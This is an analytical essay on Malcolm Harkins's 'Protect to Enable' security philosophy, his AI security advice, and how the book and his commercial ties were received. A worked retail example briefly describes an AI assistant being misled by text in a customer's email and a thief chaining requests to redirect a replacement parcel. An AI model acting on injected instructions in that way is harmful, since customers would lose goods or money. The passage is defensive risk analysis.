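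Workarounds are probably easier with AI than they were with wireless, which required a department to buy equipment. For *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom (2026) interviewed 62 data and technology executives and found huge demand for generative AI (models that produce text, images, code or other content on request) across the executives' organisations. They attribute this demand to the tools being cheap, available everywhere, easy to talk to and useful for almost any task. An employee whose company blocks a chatbot on its network can open it on a phone. This makes Harkins's mechanism plausible, though it doesn't show how many of a company's staff would use such a workaround.

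### Why AI is harder to say yes to

In his filing, Harkins compares AI with earlier changes, such as the moves from mainframes to PCs and from physical servers to the cloud, when companies also found their old controls no longer worked. The comparison supports his view that security can catch up, but two differences make AI a harder case than the wireless networks and phones in the book.

A model is less predictable than a device. A security team can check whether a phone encrypts its storage, and the answer will be the same tomorrow. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, a generative model can respond differently each time to the same request, nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular answer, and the supplier may change it with little notice. Harkins's law 6, that controls lose their effect over time, therefore applies to the approved model as well as to the controls around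 it. Some of the organisations in the study forbid employees to use generative AI unless they know enough to challenge its answers, a condition that none of the inputs to the trust calculation covers.

The other difference is that an agent can act. A search tool's wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent may send an email or change a file before anyone checks its work. Van der Meulen and colleagues also describe "autonomy creep", in which a company gives an agent one small task after another without ever reconsidering who supervises all of its work.

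Harkins has said little in public about agents. In March 2025 he mentioned them only as a possible help to security teams faced with too many alerts, much as he wrote about AI in 2016. This time he added that a company should scan any model it downloads. The CSO conference programme listed him in three sessions on 12 May 2026. One was about planning for risk when AI systems contribute to their own next versions, another challenged the assumption that a well-built, compliant AI system must be secure, and the third was about AI in attack and defence. The session descriptions don't explain how a company should control an agent.

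His employer, HiddenLayer, has been more specific. HiddenLayer (2026) reported in March that agents accounted for more than one in eight reported AI breaches, based on its survey of 250 IT and security leaders. In August it launched a product for agents that write software. In the announcement, the company criticised controls that slow developers down and described how the product can remove a password from text before it reaches the model, so the agent can keep working. Sestito said that securing these agents takes more than a choice between allowing and blocking. These statements are very close to the book's ideas on friction and limited access, but they come from the company, not Harkins.

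The friction will not disappear, though. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents become more exposed to attack as they gain access to more tools, and that securing them involves trade-offs with usability.

### An assistant with access to customer records

Harkins does not apply the five variables or the trust calculation to AI in either of the 2025 interviews. The example below does so, using an invented firm and invented numbers.

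A retailer has 100 customer service staff who handle 2,000 enquiries a day. They want an AI assistant that can look up a customer's record and draft a reply, which would save two minutes per enquiry, or about 67 hours of work a day. The firm could ban the assistant, allow it to read everything, or allow it with limits. With limits, staff could open only the record of the customer they are serving, and the assistant would never show full payment details. One enquiry in five needs those details, so staff would handle these without the assistant, and the saving would fall to about 53 hours a day.

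| Variable | Ban | Open use | Limited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and compliance | No official route for a leak, but staff may paste records into public chatbots | One stolen password exposes every customer's record | A stolen password exposes much less, and the logs show what happened |
| Cost and maintenance | Almost nothing | The assistant's licence | The licence, the filters and somebody to read the logs |
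| Productivity | No hours saved | 67 hours saved a day | 53 hours saved a day |
| Market objectives | Slower service than rivals | Earliest launch | Launch delayed while the firm sets the limits |
| Customer needs | Slow replies | Fast replies, with customers bearing the risk of a leak | Fast replies to most enquiries and better privacy |

Limited use looks best here, mainly because it keeps four-fifths of the time savings. If four enquiries in five needed payment details, limited use would save only 13 hours, and the firm might reasonably decide against it. Before launch, the firm would also have to check what data employees already have permission to open. Van der Meulen and colleagues found that AI search can turn up data that employees were always allowed to open but never knew how to find. In this firm, that might be old notes about a customer's illness.

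The trust calculation then determines how much access each request gets. Harkins gives no scale, so this example scores the source and the destination from 0 to 10 each, with higher scores meaning more trust. A total of 12 or more gets full access, 8 to 11 gets limited access, and anything lower gets none. In the last two rows, the assistant can change records as well as read them.

| Request to the assistant | Source | Destination | Total | Result |
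|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order history, from an office laptop | 8 | 6 | 14 | Allow |
| Read payment details, from an office laptop | 8 | 2 | 10 | Show the last four digits only |
| Read order history, from a personal phone | 4 | 6 | 10 | Show the latest order only |
| Read payment details, from a personal phone | 4 | 2 | 6 | Deny |
| Change a delivery address, from an office laptop | 5 | 5 | 10 | Employee confirms each change |
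| Change payment details, from an office laptop | 5 | 1 | 6 | Deny |

The source score drops from 8 in the first row to 5 in the fifth, although the employee and the laptop are the same. When the assistant only drafts replies, the employee reads each one before it goes out. Once it can change records, the firm also has to ask whether the employee wanted a particular change, because the assistant may have misunderstood or been misled by text in a customer's email. Harkins's source score covers the user's identity, device and location but not their intent, so the firm would have to add that. (In chapter 7 he suggests treating a machine that communicates with other machines as if it were a user, which would at least let the firm score the assistant separately.) The destination scores fall because a wrong change can be harder to correct than a wrong draft. For example, the firm can correct an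 address but may not recover a refund paid into a thief's account.

Suppose 400 enquiries a day involve a change of address, and the assistant saves a minute's typing on each but gets one in 200 wrong. That is two wrong addresses a day, or 500 in a year of 250 working days. If an employee spends 15 seconds confirming each change, the checks take 100 minutes a day and the net saving is five hours. The firm already saves 53 hours by letting the assistant read records, so letting it change them too adds little benefit and a good deal of new risk. The checks may also get worse with time, because an employee who has approved 199 correct changes may not look closely at the next one.

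A limit on changes per hour would help meet Harkins's goal of no material event, since it would stop a fault or an attacker from altering all the records overnight. It would not stop a fraud that needs only two steps. If the firm later lets the assistant send replacements for lost parcels, a thief can get it to change a customer's address and then send a replacement there. Each request might pass the trust calculation, which scores requests one at a time. The firm would need a separate rule, such as phoning the customer before sending a replacement to a new address.

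## How the book and the AI advice were received

Only one independent review of the book is easy to find, and it is short. Ben Rothke, an information security manager, reviewed the first edition of Harkins's book for the website of the RSA Conference, a large security industry event. He called it a good introduction and a "high-level overview" of information risk, and agreed that security teams are often out of touch with the business they protect. He noted that the book offers no single definitive solution, but seems to have meant this as a description, not a complaint.

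Most of the review restates the book's argument. Rothke doesn't ask whether restriction does more harm than good, or whether Intel's experience would apply to a bank. So the review is evidence that a practitioner thought the book a good place to start, but not that Protect to Enable works.

### Schneier's post and its readers

In *Four Irrefutable Security Laws* (2010), a post on his widely read blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier listed four laws from a talk Harkins had given and called the list a good one. When the book came out later, they became laws 2 to 5. The first edition had six laws and the second had nine.

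Schneier thought much less of another remark, in which Harkins asked how much security anyone could expect from a 99-cent mobile app. Schneier took this as a dig at open-source software and called it "just plain dumb". The first reader to comment replied that Harkins had meant cheap commercial apps with closed code. The reader was probably right, since the words Schneier quotes are about mobile apps and don't mention open source. In the 2016 edition, Harkins even argues in favour of open source, on the grounds that public scrutiny forces the code to be secure. That is too generous, because code can be public for years without anyone competent reading it. Other readers made the better objection that price is a poor guide to security. One of them mentioned that Intel's expensive processors had shipped with bugs.

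The harshest comment came from a reader who called the laws "bogus" and thought a usability expert could have written them. The same reader said that people can have security or freedom but should never count on both. If that were true, Protect to Enable could not work. Another reader, Nick P, replied with counterexamples. If a company encrypts the link that carries reports from an industrial control system to its managers, the managers still see the same numbers, probably just as quickly.

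Doug Coulter, who had designed intrusion alarms, explained that the trade-off applies to a given sensor, where the designer can only choose how easily the alarm goes off. A more sensitive setting misses fewer burglars but causes more false alarms. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error.

These blog comments are not evidence of how companies fare, but Coulter's alarm example is a clearer explanation of "tuned to target" than Harkins's own. Harkins is right to look for a better sensor before arguing about the setting, but a company that must decide this week has to use the sensor it has. Cylance faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed malware.

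### Teaching, endorsements and honours

The second edition opens with 13 endorsements. The most informative is from Andy Wasser, an associate dean at Carnegie Mellon University, who writes that students in the university's executive programme for CISOs are assigned the book on their first day. This is better evidence than praise, because students could spend that time on another book. It doesn't show what the students thought of the book, or whether the university still assigns it ten years later. The Ivey case study is also teaching material, but it covers Intel's phone programme, not the book.

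The other endorsers include the security chiefs of Microsoft, Kellogg and Kindred Healthcare. Publishers print only praise, so the endorsements can't show how many security chiefs disliked the book. Some endorsers also had ties to Harkins. Clayton Pummill ran the Security Advisor Alliance, which had given Harkins an award in November 2015. In the first edition, Harkins had thanked Mark Weatherford, a former US homeland security official, among other peers who had served as sounding boards for his ideas.

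The first edition's endorsements are similar. Jamil Farshchi of Visa wrote that Harkins would help security programmes move away from a "culture of no", and Fred Wettling of the engineering company Bechtel thought that even a "curious layman" could understand Harkins's insights. Patrick Heim, who wrote the forewords to both editions, is more useful because he admits a weakness. In the second foreword he says that influencing people's security behaviour is complicated and that research on it is limited, and much of Harkins's argument about workarounds depends on how people behave.

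Harkins's honours are mostly for his career. The RSA Conference gave him an award for security practice in 2010, and in 2012 he received a leadership award from (ISC)², a professional body for security staff, and a place on *Computerworld*'s list of 100 leading IT executives. The first edition's author biography already lists all three, so they can't be judgments of the book. HiddenLayer (2026) announced in March 2026 that Harkins had entered the CSO Hall of Fame, which recognises security leaders whose careers have advanced the practice of managing information risk. Such an award shows that his profession respects him, but it doesn't require anyone to test his claims.

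### What other security chiefs say

*Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Ruth, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, although it was not about Harkins. It reports interviews with 16 current and former CISOs in technology, finance, healthcare and higher education, conducted between June and September 2023. All 16 said their responsibility was to help the organisation meet its business goals. One said, "My job isn't to make us the most secure". Another compared security to seatbelts, which let cars go faster.

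This shows that Harkins's view of the job is common among security chiefs, at least in the United States, where all the participants worked, though they may not have got it from him. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts or through other participants, so the sample may lean towards people who think alike. The researchers presented this emphasis on enabling the business as something earlier studies had not captured. Their study came 12 years after Harkins's first edition, so academics had probably paid little attention to the idea, although practitioners had been discussing it for years.

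The study is also relevant to the rubber-stamp objection. Ruth and colleagues found that security weaknesses persisted mainly because business needs limited which fixes made sense, not because the fixes were technically impossible. Harkins could say that these companies had accepted a reasonable risk, while a critic could say that their CISOs had learned to approve whatever the business wanted. The interviews don't show which reading is right, because the CISOs were describing their own decisions. The CISOs also lacked good measures of what a control is worth to the business, so they often had to rely on persuasion and compromise.

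There is much less evidence about the AI advice than about the book, and so far the advice rests mostly on Harkins's own reasoning and experience. He has given it mainly in interviews, a filing with a US standards body and an article he wrote with a consultant. Independent work by van der Meulen and colleagues and by Forrester is only indirectly relevant, because neither tested his advice.

### How the book changed when its author changed jobs

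Harkins wrote the first edition at Intel and published the second while working at Cylance. Several of the changes suited his new employer.

| | First edition (Intel) | Second edition (Cylance) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Compromise is inevitable | Attempts are inevitable, but tools can stop 99 percent or more of malicious code |
| Emphasis of the security architecture | Surviving attacks and recovering from them | Preventing attacks, then surviving the few that get through |
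| What makes a device trustworthy | Mainly security features built into its hardware | Proof that malware can't run on it, as well as hardware features |
| Laws of information risk | Six | Nine, including law 7, that malicious code must run before it can do harm |

Law 7 describes the moment at which Cylance's product acts. Harkins also names the company several times, for instance when reporting that Dell uses its technology to protect the start-up software in business PCs. He is now more critical of Intel, and mentions MIT researchers who suggested that SGX, a security feature of Intel's processors, had weaknesses.

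Intel, however, stood to gain from the first edition's security architecture, which gave more access to devices with hardware security, because it sold processors. It also owned the antivirus maker McAfee at the time. According to Book Business' *Apress unveils open access book publishing program for the tech community*, Intel was helping Apress produce at least ten books in its free series, in which Harkins's first edition appeared.

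Machine learning improved between the two editions, and Harkins may have joined Cylance because its product had convinced him, so none of this shows that he changed his mind for money. He writes in the second edition that his team at Intel had left things out of the architecture because they didn't yet fully understand which controls they would need. But the timing doesn't show whether the conviction or the job came first, which is a good reason to want outside evidence for the 99 percent figure.

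Rothke reviewed the first edition, so his review doesn't help here. He repeats its claim that compromise is inevitable and that surviving it is therefore a key part of the strategy.

Even if Cylance's figure was right, the first edition's assumption still held for any company that faced many attacks. Suppose a company faces 1,000 malware attempts a year and its software has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99 to the 1,000th power, or about one in 23,000. Even at 99.9 percent, the company would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through the year without an infection. Prevention would mainly reduce the number of infections it had to survive.

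### Is the AI advice a sales pitch?

Harkins now advises companies to protect their AI while working for HiddenLayer, which sells that protection. HiddenLayer (2026) announced on 2 September 2026 that it had raised $100 million from investors. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported that the company would use the money to expand its runtime security, which protects AI systems while they are in use, including agents that write software. Harkins complains that "responsible AI" policies neglect what happens once a model is in use, which is the gap this product is supposed to fill. His advice to scan downloaded models also suits HiddenLayer, whose platform covers the security of the AI supply chain.

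Harkins was already making the enabling argument in 2011, when he gave Intel's security group the "Protect to Enable" mission, four years before he joined Cylance and 12 years before he joined HiddenLayer. Between those two jobs he was chief security and trust officer at Epiphany Systems and coached other CISOs, according to Zero Networks' *The Network Edge* (2022). The passage telling security teams to work out how to say yes is almost identical in both editions of the book, although much else changed. This is a good defence of the mission, but not of his later claims about particular technologies.

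His defenders could also point out that Harkins attacks his own industry for profiting from insecurity, as he does again in the second edition's preface. But this argument is weakened by Cylance's position as a competitor to established antivirus companies, since it benefited when customers lost faith in them. Similarly, HiddenLayer now uses the 2019 bypass, which embarrassed Cylance, to promote its own products.

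Harkins's advice is more credible when his employer, HiddenLayer, doesn't profit from it. The warning screen he suggests for ChatGPT, for example, needs no HiddenLayer product, and a company can decide who is responsible for its AI or lift a temporary ban without buying anything.

A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason for caution when the seller is also the main source of the evidence, as with the 99 percent figure, Harkins's chart of controls that miss attacks on AI, and HiddenLayer's survey on how many companies depend on AI. The claim that ordinary security tools can miss an attack on a model has better support, because Skylight's researchers bypassed Cylance's product almost three years before HiddenLayer existed. But their work doesn't show how often criminals attack companies' models, which a buyer would need to know before deciding how much to spend.

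Other parts of his thinking don't depend on the seller. Law 6, on the decay of controls, has some support from the Oxford interviews. A company can also ask staff which tools they use and why they avoid the approved ones, to check for itself whether its controls drive people to workarounds.
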